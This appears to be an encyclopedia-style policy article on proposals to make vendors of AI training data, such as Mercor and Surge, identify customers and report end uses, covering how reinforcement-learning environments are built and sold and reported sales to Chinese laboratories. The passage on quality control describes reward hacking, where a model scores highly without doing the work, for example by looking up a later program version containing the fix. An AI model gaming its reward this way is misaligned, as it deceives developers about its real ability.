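# Customer identification and end-use reporting for vendors of AI training data

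## What data vendors sell and what customer checks are

Customer identification and end-use reporting is a proposed form of AI regulation that would require data vendors to identify each customer and tell an authority how the customer intends to use what it buys. Data vendors are companies, such as Surge AI, Mercor, Turing and Scale AI, that make training material and sell it to AI developers. Banks already have similar duties, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed them for cloud-computing providers. Data vendors do not appear to have such duties anywhere.

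For years, data vendors mainly supplied people who wrote example answers for chatbots or picked the better of two replies. A growing part of the trade is now simulated workplaces where AI agents, which are models that operate software on their own, practise jobs.

### One simulated office, from order to delivery

This practice uses reinforcement learning, which Barber and Denain describe in a study for the research group Epoch AI. The model receives a task and a set of actions it can take, and makes an attempt. A grader scores the attempt, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that successful strategies become more likely. A reinforcement-learning environment is the setting for the attempt, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program with files in it. An expert task is a piece of professional work written by a specialist,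 with a way to grade attempts at it. The verifier is the program or scoring guide that decides whether the model completed the task.

Contracts in this trade are confidential, but vendors have published enough about their products to piece together a typical sale. It usually starts with a sample. In a talk transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that most customers order by the task. A laboratory that likes the form of some legal work, for example, might pay $2,000 for each further task of that kind. Others buy ready-made sets that Mercor sells to several customers, and a few hire experts by the hour. The laboratory may also dictate the technical form. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, believe that Anthropic requires its vendors to use particular software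 frameworks in most domains.

A buyer might order a simulated customer-support office. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail one that Surge AI built, which imitates the support desk of a fictional online shop for computer parts. The AI agent has 23 software tools for tasks such as searching orders, updating tickets and processing returns. The shop's files hold more than 2,500 linked records, including those of customers, products and warranties. The builders included flaws found in real business data, such as conflicting timestamps, and a search function that stops at ten results without indicating that more exist. The environment is a self-contained software package, so the buyer can run many copies at once on its own machines without needing anything further from the vendor.

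Specialists fill such an office with believable work. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor did this for the agent test of the same name, which is public and so not itself a product for sale. The 256 experts who took part included former consultants, investment bankers and corporate lawyers. Teams of them took roles such as partner, analyst and client, and worked through an invented project for five to ten days, writing emails and producing spreadsheets and slides. The resulting files, 166 per project on average, became the simulated office. Experts then wrote tasks that an agent could solve only from those files, and tested drafts on leading models. Colleagues who had not seen the tasks solved a fifth of them from scratch, and found minor faults in one in ten.

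A few lines of code can verify a sum, but the verifier for office work is usually a rubric, a list of statements that are each true or false of the agent's answer. One statement in Surge's office is that the reply points out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card. A second language model checks each statement, and the agent's reward in training is the share that are true. An answer that satisfies three of four statements earns 0.75, but Surge reports it as a failure because a pass requires all four. Foody argues that people must write these rubrics because a model cannot reliably list its own mistakes. He has an interest in saying so, and he concedes exceptions for some coding work and for weaker models that learn from stronger ones. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's technical report on its own model, describes AI agents generating thousands of environments and tasks,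 including rubrics.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an openly available model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, on 1,000 tasks. The model attempted each task 16 times, each time in a fresh copy of the office, and the training algorithm compared the 16 scores and reinforced what the better attempts did. After one pass through the tasks, the model's success rate on 150 unseen ones rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Its success rate also rose from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, an outside test that spans 32 applications and is mostly unrelated to customer support. The experiment covered only one model and did not compare Surge's environment with a cheaper one, so it cannot establish that Surge's craftsmanship caused the wider gain. The gain still makes it harder to regulate by purpose, because an environment bought for one job can improve a model at others.

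Laboratories decide what to order next by looking at what the model still gets wrong. In one of Surge's trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was asked for all November orders of a product, received ten results reaching back only to the 18th, and treated them as the full list. A laboratory that sees this knows what kind of task it needs more of. Laboratories also keep buying because tasks stop being useful as the model improves. The training algorithm learns by comparing the scores of different attempts at a task, so the model has to fail sometimes and succeed sometimes. People in the trade told Barber and Denain that they want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Some laboratories may buy 50,000 tasks a month, according to Foody. The software copies last longer. Kourabi and Patel write that laboratories buy a replica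 website once and reuse it for later models.

### Prices, quality and the size of the market

Most of what outsiders know about prices comes from Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in early 2026, nine in calls and nine in writing. The interviewees worked at environment start-ups, leading laboratories and "neolabs" (newer, smaller developers). The study identifies them only by role, and several of its figures come from one or two people.

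A faithful copy of a complex workplace program such as Slack costs around $300,000, according to a single interviewee. Kourabi and Patel put the price of plain website replicas at about $20,000. Several interviewees said a task costs $200 to $2,000, though the hardest software work can reach $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Two founders said independently that an exclusive sale costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A vendor therefore needs four or five non-exclusive sales to match the revenue from one exclusive sale, which suggests that a rule closing off part of the market would most hurt vendors that sell the same product to many buyers.

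Quality control constrains supply more than money does. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck", and explained that experts are easy to find but hard to manage and check. The most common worry was reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the work, for example by looking up a later version of the program that already contains the fix. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of revision. A researcher at one laboratory complained of a large number of useless environments on the market, mostly buggy copies of websites. Chinese buyers have had the same trouble. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site 虎嗅网, reports that developers there now test what they buy and blacklist suppliers whose data is disorderly. An authority that counted only environments or dollars would therefore learn little about what a buyer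 had gained.

The market has grown a good deal since those interviews. Foody now gives a range of $50 to $10,000 per task. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that Mercor's annualized revenue (the latest month multiplied by twelve) passed $2 billion in June, and that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Handshake, a former graduate-jobs site, has reached nearly $1 billion on the same measure, up from at most $10 million a year before. Firms that specialise in environments are mostly much smaller. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 of them, and nearly all had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.

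Vendors' customers are also changing. They are still mostly AI laboratories, but that may not be true in a few years. About 91% of Mercor's $614 million in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, according to a financial document summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor expects start-ups and large ordinary companies to bring in more revenue than the model builders by 2028. That is a forecast for investors, but its direction fits what the company does. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes selling the methods developed for the laboratories to application makers and the Fortune 500.

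### Who is buying, what for, and who can stop it

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty is a legal duty to establish and record who a customer is before or while serving it. For example, if a bakery company applies for a business bank account and two sisters own the bakery through a holding company, the bank must identify the sisters, who are the beneficial owners. A 2016 US rule requires financial institutions to identify and verify the natural persons behind such a customer, as America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Streamlines Customer Due Diligence Requirements* explains. For data vendors, "beneficial owner" has to be defined slightly more broadly, since the relevant owner may be a parent company.

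How often to check is a policy choice. In February 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes office, stopped requiring banks to repeat the ownership check at every new account. Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026) lists three occasions that still require a check: when the customer opens a first account, when facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for one. The question of how often to repeat checks would also arise for a data vendor that fills repeat orders every month.

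The bank will also ask what the account is for, and the sisters answer that it is for takings, wages and flour. If large transfers from abroad then start to arrive, the bank may send the authorities a suspicious-activity report. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, treats checking who the customer is and checking their purpose as parts of customer due diligence. An end-use report is a filing that tells an authority what a purchase is to be used for. It resembles the bank's question about purpose, except that the answer goes to the authority even when nothing looks wrong.

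Someone needs a separate legal power to freeze the sisters' money, because the ownership record and the report don't do that. BlueDot's outline of a scheme for cloud providers separates these functions in the same way. Providers would keep records and report suspicious activity, and the government could also be given the power to have a developer cut off.

For data vendors, the three parts of a customer check differ greatly in difficulty. A start-up with two customers knows who they are, unless one is a reseller or a subsidiary. Purpose is harder to establish, and the evidence on it is mixed. Barber and Denain found that vendors do not always see how buyers use their products. One founder, asked whether customers used the environments for reinforcement learning or to generate model solutions for a simpler kind of training, said it would be "pretty hard to answer". Hovde (2025), in *Foreign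 influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, argues that vendors work so closely with their customers that they learn a great deal about the models in development and the specific abilities the customers want to improve. These accounts can both be true, because a vendor knows from the order which skill the data is meant to teach, but may not know which model will be trained on it, by what method, or how often the buyer will reuse the package in later years. A vendor can decline a sale, but a duty to identify and report would not oblige it to do so, and would not by itself entitle the authority to forbid the sale.

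### Two aims

People who favour customer checks for data vendors may have either of two aims. The restriction aim is to keep training data from named countries or companies. Hovde, for example, is concerned that foreign competitors might obtain valuable American data and know-how. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that American vendors already sell to Chinese laboratories and that Mercor is looking for more such clients. The detection aim is to learn who is training general autonomous agents, wherever they are.

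Restricting sales depends almost entirely on the customer's identity. The vendor checks the customer and its owners against a list and refuses the sale if any of them match, whatever the customer says it intends to do with the data. The vendor must check before delivery, because nobody can recall a self-contained package once the buyer has copied it.

For detection, by contrast, a customer's purpose matters far more than its nationality. A rule that covered only foreign customers, as the Commerce Department's cloud proposal does, would miss OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are among the vendors' largest buyers. One vendor's files also wouldn't reveal much. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, each of which would see only its own part of the work. An authority would therefore have to pool the vendors' reports to notice that one customer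 was buying training environments for every kind of office work at once.

Even a truthful statement of purpose may mislead. Foody says Mercor trained an open model on 1,800 professional tasks, using about $500,000 of computing. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, and it also improved on tests of a different design. These are a vendor's results for its own product, though they agree in direction with Surge's. At $2,000 each, the tasks would cost $3.6 million. A mid-sized software firm that wanted a legal assistant could afford that, and would truthfully give that purpose on the form. A reporting threshold low enough to cover such an order would also cover many companies with no interest in general agents.

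The two aims can also conflict. Detection depends on buyers staying in the open market and answering candidly, but a laboratory that expects a refusal has reason to order through an intermediary, find a domestic supplier, or generate its own environments, as *MiMo-V2.6* did. The authority would then lose sight of the buyers it had restricted. Under a rule written only for detection, with quarterly filings and no power to block a sale, the authority might learn accurately that a company on its list had taken delivery two months earlier, but it could not have prevented the sale.

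## Reported sales by American vendors to Chinese laboratories

American data vendors sell training material to Chinese AI laboratories, and in December 2026 Mercor's chief executive confirmed that his company does. The type and amount of material they sell are much less certain. Vendors rarely name their customers, so outsiders depend on journalists' sources, material reporters have obtained, and analysts' guesses.

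### The $500 million estimate

The most quoted figure, about $500 million a year, comes from an investigation by Anna Tong published in Forbes on 5 August 2026. It is the combined amount that the six largest Chinese laboratories reportedly spend with American data-labelling companies. According to Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article that summarises the investigation, two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure, which they based on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Those executives could know what their own companies pay, but they would have had to guess at their competitors' spending. The entrepreneurs also work in a trade that attracts more investment the larger its market looks. The figure is therefore an informed but secondhand estimate, not a total of invoices.

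EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that the $500 million is for data-labelling services in general, and that Forbes gave no separate amount for reinforcement-learning environments. Some of the money may have bought the older kind of chatbot data.

Two other figures from the investigation allow a rough check of the $500 million estimate. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories, and AfterQuery, a younger rival, has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Mercor's first-half revenue was $614 million and sales were climbing, so its second-quarter revenue was more than $307 million. At June's pace of about $167 million a month, it was at most about $500 million. Mercor's Chinese sales were therefore $6 million to $10 million for the quarter, or $25 million to $40 million a year.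 Unless AfterQuery sells far more than the reported minimum, the two companies together account for less than a fifth of the estimated $500 million, so either other vendors, such as Surge, have large unpublished Chinese sales or the estimate is too high.

The $500 million figure is also hard to reconcile with a Chinese estimate. 虎嗅's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's whole core budget for high-end training data at between one and two billion yuan, roughly $150 million to $300 million. If that is right, Chinese laboratories cannot be spending $500 million on high-end data from American vendors alone. Both figures could be right if much of the $500 million pays for simpler labelling, or if the Chinese figure excludes foreign purchases. The $500 million figure therefore probably overstates the trade in environments and expert tasks.

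Even at face value, the sum averages only about $83 million for each of the six laboratories. Hovde put each leading laboratory's 2025 spending on data annotation at roughly $1 billion.

### Which vendors, which buyers

Public claims about particular sales go back at least to January 2026, when Kourabi and Patel, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, said they "think" Surge sells to Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot and Z.ai. They also said they believe that access to these environments "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 models. They gave no documents or named sources for either statement. SemiAnalysis follows this market closely and its opinion deserves some weight, but others tend to omit the hedges when they repeat it. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher 2026), an article for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, introduces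 the passage as expert speculation but then quotes it without "we think" or "we believe".

Forbes also reported that American vendors sent sales teams to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, where Chinese laboratories had lists of what they wanted. Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Forbes added that Mercor had hired an engagement manager for the region, and that Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, had travelled to China to meet laboratory executives. Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor declined to comment, while AfterQuery and Surge said that they do not disclose customers. None of them denied selling to China, but this is weak evidence that they do, since a vendor bound by confidentiality clauses might give the same answer if it had no Chinese customers.

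Tencent's list is evidence of what one buyer wanted, but nobody has reported that a vendor filled the order. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published its own investigation on 11 November. It said that environments for cybersecurity or biology might have harmful uses, but did not establish that any reported sale covered those fields. It also cautioned that training on coding work does not by itself make a model good at hacking.

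That investigation named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese laboratories: Mercor, Surge, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. According to EconoTimes, the kind of work and the strength of the evidence varied by company, so the list does not show that all nine sold environments. The best-supported case is Mercor and Alibaba, which two newsrooms connected, apparently from different material. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold Alibaba environments for software engineering. Forbes had earlier described communications that suggested purchase arrangements between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but did not identify what was bought.

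Scale AI walked away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national-security grounds. Citing two people with knowledge of the plan, Osawa reports that Mercor, by contrast, intends to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients.

### The December dispute

In early December the founders of Micro1, a competing vendor, and of Scale AI publicly criticised Mercor for its Chinese sales. According to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, an article on the Russian business site RB.RU that recounts Forbes's reporting, Mercor's critics also accused it of helping Chinese clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, rejected that accusation but confirmed that Mercor has Chinese clients, and said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue.

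The critics are not neutral, because both companies compete with Mercor. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) described Mercor recruiters approaching Micro1's employees that February with "extremely aggressive" offers. Foody's admission is better evidence that American vendors sell to China than anything his rivals said, because he made it against his own commercial interest.

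His "less than 1%" is harder to assess, since Forbes had reported about 2% for the second quarter. Growth could explain the drop. Mercor had told investors that it expected annualized revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of the year, up from between $1.2 billion and $2 billion in the second quarter. If Chinese sales had stayed flat while the total doubled, their share would have halved. Mercor could also be defining Chinese clients more narrowly, for instance by excluding a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. At either percentage, Mercor could give up these sales without much harm, but AfterQuery probably could not. Its $50 million from Chinese customers equals a sixth of investors' April valuation of the company, which 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* reports was $300 million.

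The accusation about copying is more serious, and the public evidence does not settle it. Vendors develop methods and grading rules on custom projects for American laboratories, then use what they learned to make standard packages for several buyers. A Chinese customer that buys one may benefit from work that OpenAI or Anthropic paid for, even if the vendor hands over none of those laboratories' files. Whether that counts as helping to copy a model depends on how closely the package resembles the custom work, and judging that requires access to both.

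### Do four companies hold most of the market?

Supporters of customer checks sometimes argue that the trade is concentrated enough to supervise. Dagher writes that four US companies hold more than 75% of the market. He attributes this figure only to "one industry count", without saying who did the count or naming the companies. It is also unclear whether "this market" means environments, expert-made data or all custom training data.

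The four companies' three-quarters share looks too high if it covers everything that laboratories spend on training data. *Feeding the machine*, an article on the trade, says that there are no good statistics, but gives a rough estimate from investors and insiders of over $10 billion for 2025. Three-quarters of that would be $7.5 billion. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue at a little over $1.4 billion. Surge took in about $1.2 billion that year, according to a Forbes estimate cited by 虎嗅, and Mercor made less than $614 million in 2025. Those three come to about $3.2 billion, so the fourth company would have needed more than $4 billion, making it by far the largest. This comparison mixes two years and relies on a rough total. The $10 billion may also include what laboratories pay their own annotators. If so, the vendors' market is smaller and the four companies' share of it is larger.

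The claim is also hard to reconcile with Kourabi and Patel's count of dozens of small environment makers. Palazzolo argues in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that such start-ups have no lasting advantage over one another.

Rankings also go out of date quickly, so the four largest vendors today may not be the four in Dagher's count. Several laboratories mostly stopped using Scale after Meta bought into it in 2025, because they did not want Meta to see what data they were ordering. AfterQuery's reported valuation rose from $300 million to $3.2 billion between April and September 2026. Acquisitions push the market towards concentration. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), for example, describes Mercor's purchase of a start-up that builds environments.

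If the figure is nonetheless right, an authority could cover most sales by supervising four companies, which would take only a small staff. But a rule limited to the four largest vendors would miss at least five of the nine companies that ChinaTalk's investigation linked to Chinese laboratories, and a buyer refused by a large vendor could go to a small one. King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, an article about a congressman's call to stop the sales, also names four vendors: Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing. They are reported to have done business with Chinese laboratories, but nothing in the article suggests that they are the four largest.

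Dagher's better argument is that a vendor has only a handful of well-known customers, whereas a company that sells access to a chatbot may have millions. Most environment start-ups have so few customers that recording who they are would take perhaps a few hours. This is true however many sellers the market has, so customer checks are practical regardless of the 75% figure.

### What the purchases did for the models

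No published evidence shows how much American data improved any Chinese model. Kourabi and Patel reason partly from the skills that developers advertise, and they attribute announced improvements in making slides or spreadsheets directly to additional reinforcement learning. They may well be right, but this does not show who made the training environments, and Chinese laboratories have sources other than American vendors. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, the public code-hosting site.

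More direct evidence comes from the vendors' own experiments, which show that their expert tasks can improve Chinese models. In September, Mercor published a guide on training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the share that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Surge trained Z.ai's GLM 4.6 on its customer-support office and produced a gain of about the same size. But in both cases the vendor did the training, on a model that anyone can download, and neither result shows that Alibaba or Z.ai bought the same material or gained as much from it.

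The laboratories have better evidence of whether the data is useful. According to 虎嗅, large Chinese buyers run ablation tests on each supplier's data, training a model with and without it and comparing the results. Repeat purchases are therefore a sign that a buyer found the data useful, though they do not show how useful it was. AfterQuery's recurring revenue suggests that some buyers did find it useful. Some of the benefit may not appear in test scores, since Forbes reported that ready-made data may save Chinese laboratories time they would have spent trying out training methods.

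Journalists have investigated Mercor's sales to Chinese laboratories, which account for 1% or 2% of its revenue, but have reported almost nothing about American buyers. Most of the rest of Mercor's revenue comes from American laboratories, and 茄子 names several of them, including newer ones such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Readers cannot tell from the names which of these companies is training a general autonomous agent, or which skills it is trying to add. Reported sales provide some support for the restriction aim, but there is no comparable evidence for the detection aim because nobody has published a breakdown of what even one American laboratory buys.

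### What a customer record would have contained

If American vendors had been under a KYC duty since January 2026, the most useful information in their files would have been their customers' names. Mercor's files would have listed Alibaba if it was a customer, and Surge's would have shown whether Kourabi and Patel were right about Moonshot and Z.ai. An inspector could have settled in an afternoon what took two newsrooms several months. The Alibaba employee in Forbes's account shows why the duty has to cover the real customer as well as the person named on the order. Mercor would have had to establish whether the employee was buying for Alibaba and, if so, record Alibaba as the customer.

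Records that only identify customers contain no prices, so an authority could not have used them to calculate the $500 million total. It would also have needed all the vendors to report what each customer paid, and to report it to the same place. From Mercor's files alone, it could have found at most a tenth of the total. Unless the vendors also described what they sold, the total would have combined sales of simple labelling with sales of environments. Without those descriptions, the authority also could not have told from customers' names whether Mercor's products for Chinese clients drew on its work for OpenAI and Anthropic.

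Tencent's request in Seoul would probably not have been reported, because a rule modeled on the banks' rules would apply only once a vendor agrees to a sale. Scale's refusal of ByteDance in 2024 would have gone unrecorded for the same reason. This is a serious gap for the detection aim, because a request for data on self-improving AI is better evidence of a laboratory's intentions than most completed purchases are. Banks in many countries must report suspicious transactions even when they are only attempted. A rule for data vendors could treat requests the same way, though this would produce many more filings.

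Data can also be stolen from a vendor. Hackers broke into Mercor in March 2026, and Meta paused its contracts with the company as a result. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, argues that such breaches threaten the advantage American laboratories get from specialised data. Anyone who obtained Mercor's material through the breach would not appear in its customer files, however carefully Mercor kept them.

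## The proposals to put customer checks on data vendors

At least two written proposals would require data vendors to find out who their customers are. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) would require vendors to tell the government which developers ask for certain datasets. Dagher proposes banning sales to listed Chinese AI developers and making vendors check every other buyer. Other suggestions are weaker or narrower. Hovde wants the US Commerce Department to get to know the vendors, and Representative Michael McCaul wants vendors to give up either their Chinese clients or their US government contracts.

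### Two versions of a legal duty

Hausenloy and colleagues start by asking how a government can supervise the most capable AI models wherever companies build them. When they first published, in December 2024, most plans relied on tracking computing power or testing finished models. They point out that nobody can yet reliably monitor what a developer does with a running data centre, and that tests can miss some of what a model can do. Regulators can also look at training data, and can do so earlier, because a developer has to obtain the data before training a model on it.

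The paper surveys about fifteen measures, recommends five, and proposes introducing them in three phases. Its know-your-customer duty would require vendors to verify the identity of developers "requesting certain datasets" and disclose it to the government. A separate reporting duty would require vendors and developers above a threshold to show the datasets to a third-party evaluator.

Read literally, the word "requesting" would extend this proposal to requests that never lead to a sale, such as the one Tencent reportedly prepared for Seoul.

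The phrase "certain datasets" is harder to interpret. Much of the paper is about models that acquire a specific dangerous ability, such as designing biological weapons, which suggests a short list of hazardous datasets. A simulated customer-support office would not be on that list, even though Surge's experiment suggests that training in one can make an agent better at unrelated work. But the paper also argues that high-quality data is scarce and that controlling access to it could slow the growth of AI models in general. That argument would justify a much longer list, which is what someone would need to find out who is building general agents.

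Their definition of a vendor is also wide. It covers photo libraries such as Shutterstock and public marketplaces such as Kaggle, where anyone can download a dataset, as well as Scale and Surge. Identifying everyone who downloads a file from Kaggle would be far harder than identifying an environment start-up's few customers, so a rule for environments and expert tasks would need a narrower definition.

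Dagher starts from China's progress in AI, so his proposal is more specific about whom to stop. A government agency would keep a list of Chinese developers to which vendors could not sell. Before selling to anyone else, a vendor would have to establish who really owns the customer and what the customer will train with the data. The rule would cover several kinds of material, from reasoning written out by experts to reinforcement-learning environments, and the agency would update these categories and the list of developers over time. Dagher would create the rule by extending the Data Security Program, the Justice Department's existing rules on bulk personal data.

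A vendor would be liable if it ignored obvious signs that a customer was not what it claimed to be. Suppose Alibaba is on the list, and an unknown company in Singapore orders 1,000 coding tasks. If the payment comes from an Alibaba account and the vendor delivers anyway, it has ignored an obvious sign. A request to test the tasks on Alibaba's Qwen models would be a much weaker sign, because anyone can download and train those models. A vendor that asked the right questions and received convincing forged documents would presumably not be liable. Vendors would need guidance on the cases in between. Without it, cautious vendors would turn away legitimate customers, and others would avoid checking closely.

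Violators would face the penalties in IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind the existing programme, which include civil fines and criminal prosecution. Dagher also expects informants to help, because an existing whistleblower law offers rewards of 10% to 30% for reporting violations, from a pool of $300 million. He thinks this would work especially well in an industry where a few firms employ tens of thousands of contractors each. I doubt that most of those contractors would have much to report. A lawyer who writes grading rules for a vendor sees the task but does not need to know who is buying it. The sales staff, managers and engineers who deal with the customer do know, but there are far fewer of them.

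### Learning about the trade first

In a September 2025 paper, Hovde, policy director of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, build relationships with American vendors, learn about their overseas operations and teach them the export rules. The bureau would also assess whether it needs new controls on the software that vendors sell alongside their data. Vendors would not have to identify their customers. Her reason is that much of the trade lies outside the bureau's authority, although some datasets may come to contain know-how that the export rules already control.

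Her paper focuses more on a risk that customer records would not reveal. A foreign investor with a stake in a vendor might learn what American laboratories are ordering without buying any tasks. She therefore wants to require foreign investors in these companies to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the interagency body that reviews such deals. This would check the vendor's owners instead of its customers, and a government worried about leaks to China would probably want both checks.

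Hovde also reports that several American companies run labelling operations inside China to serve Chinese customers, partly because Chinese AI companies can face government rules requiring them to use data processed in mainland China. If a customer-check duty applied only when data left the United States, a vendor could fill these orders through its Chinese subsidiary without checking its customers. To cover such orders, the duty would have to apply wherever the company did the work.

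She does not want to cut American vendors off from foreign markets in general. She argues that if they lose customers abroad, foreign vendors may come to dominate the trade, and the United States would then know less about how other countries build their models. A ban limited to listed Chinese developers is consistent with her advice, since she also wants strong boundaries against competitor nations. Checking every buyer is harder to reconcile with it, because the checks would add cost and delay for the Indian or European customers she hopes American vendors will keep.

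Congress has gone about as far as Hovde's advice. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report, which found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a post on Scale AI's website, Fenkell (2026) writes that the committees recommended that Congress examine these sales.

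The finding carries political weight, but it may not add much evidence. The investigation was mainly about American companies that use Chinese models. Its foreword names three businesses that received document requests: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. None of them is a data vendor. Unless the committees' classified briefings covered the vendors, the finding probably relies on what journalists had already reported.

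No bill to impose customer checks on data vendors appears to have followed. When Fenkell described Washington's interest in the sales on 5 December, the only congressional step he mentioned was the committees' recommendation.

### Pressure through government contracts

McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made his demand in August 2026. King reports him saying that a company wanting US government business should not help "a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI". His demand was a statement to a newspaper, not a draft law, and the only penalty it implies is the loss of government contracts.

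How much that would hurt depends on the vendor. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on American reporting, says Surge has held small contracts with the US Army and Air Force, and Mercor reportedly won a government contract in July. It mentions no government contracts for AfterQuery, which depends on Chinese customers much more than Mercor does. If AfterQuery has no government work, McCaul's demand gives it no reason to change. Mercor could easily afford to comply but doesn't seem to have been persuaded, since Osawa reported its plans for Asia three months later.

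The demand also depends on one particular list. The Pentagon designates Chinese military companies, while the Commerce Department keeps a separate Entity List for export controls. The House Homeland Security Committee says the Entity List includes Zhipu, the developer also known as Z.ai. Dagher proposes that the Justice Department's programme create another list. A customer could be on one list but not another, so any law would need to specify which list applies.

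Fenkell wants a broader standard, under which companies that supply data to the US military would serve only the United States and its allies and partners. Scale says it already refuses to sell to Chinese laboratories. Scale would gain from a rule that it already meets and some competitors do not, but its refusal of ByteDance in 2024 is some evidence that the policy is more than marketing. In October, the CASE report had added to the pressure on vendors. *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026), an article for the conservative news site Townhall, summarises the report as warning that the sales endanger national security and America's lead in technology.

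Chinese state media objected within two days of McCaul's remarks. The Global Times commentary *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026) argues that the trade is based on cost, quality and efficiency, and that breaking it up would make everyone pay more. It adds that foreign partners will stop trusting American companies if politicians can force those companies to drop customers, and that restrictions only strengthen China's resolve to become self-reliant.

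The point about trust is serious, and Hovde raises a similar concern about losing foreign markets. The appeal to market logic is less convincing because China's commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting the transfer of their key training data abroad, as Dagher notes. The commentary also describes American companies as suppliers of high-end, expert-level data and Chinese ones as suppliers of cheap basic annotation. That description helps the other side, since it implies that a ban would hurt most in expert data. As for self-reliance, a ban could raise Chinese laboratories' costs for a few years and still leave them with a stronger domestic industry afterwards, so the case for a ban depends partly on how much those years are worth.

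### The argument over copying

The main objection to all of these proposals is that data is too easy to copy to be controlled. Hausenloy and colleagues, who favour controls, set out the problem. A dataset is just as useful after another developer has used it, and copies cost almost nothing and are as good as the original. A valuable dataset can fit on a hard drive, and encryption can hide its transfer, whereas large-scale computing needs buildings and specialised hardware. Ten laboratories could run the same smuggled training environment on the same day, while a smuggled chip can work in only one data centre at a time.

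Dagher replies that a vendor's few customers keep coming back for new work to fix whatever their models still get wrong. Hovde had written a year earlier that successful vendors do not make "one-and-done" sales. If that is right, a copy of a vendor's old files is a poor substitute for a supplier that can respond to a model's latest failures.

Prices give the reply some support, since laboratories would not pay several times more for exclusive sales if copies routinely reached their competitors. But a laboratory that has paid for exclusivity has every reason to guard the data, while a front company buying for a listed developer wants to pass it on. The higher price therefore shows that buyers can keep training data secret when they want to, but it is little evidence about buyers that don't want to.

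A copied set of tasks also loses some of its value because it was not made for the model that will train on it. Suppose a laboratory obtains 1,000 tasks that a vendor wrote for a competitor. If its own model already solves 300 of them nearly every time and never solves another 500, only the remaining 200 are useful for training. But tasks that have become too easy for a leading model may be at the right level for a weaker one, so a laboratory some months behind could get good use out of tasks that its competitor has finished with.

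The reply is weakest for ready-made products, which buyers can run and reuse without the vendor's help. Dagher's proposed rule would apply to data sold as a service and designed to a customer's specification, a limit he chose partly for legal reasons. It would exempt environments and datasets open to the general public. A ready-made set sold privately to five laboratories is neither custom nor public, so the rule does not clearly cover or exempt it. If the rule did not cover such sets, vendors could avoid it by selling Chinese clients more standard packages and less custom work. Those packages may already include lessons learned on American projects.

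Tracing copies is possible in principle. Hausenloy and colleagues recommend canary tokens, which are unique strings that a producer hides in its data. If a model later reproduces the string, its developer probably trained on that data. Canary tokens suit text that a model learns to imitate, but they are likely to work less well for reinforcement-learning environments, because the model learns mainly from the scores of its own attempts and may never repeat a string it has only read in a task.

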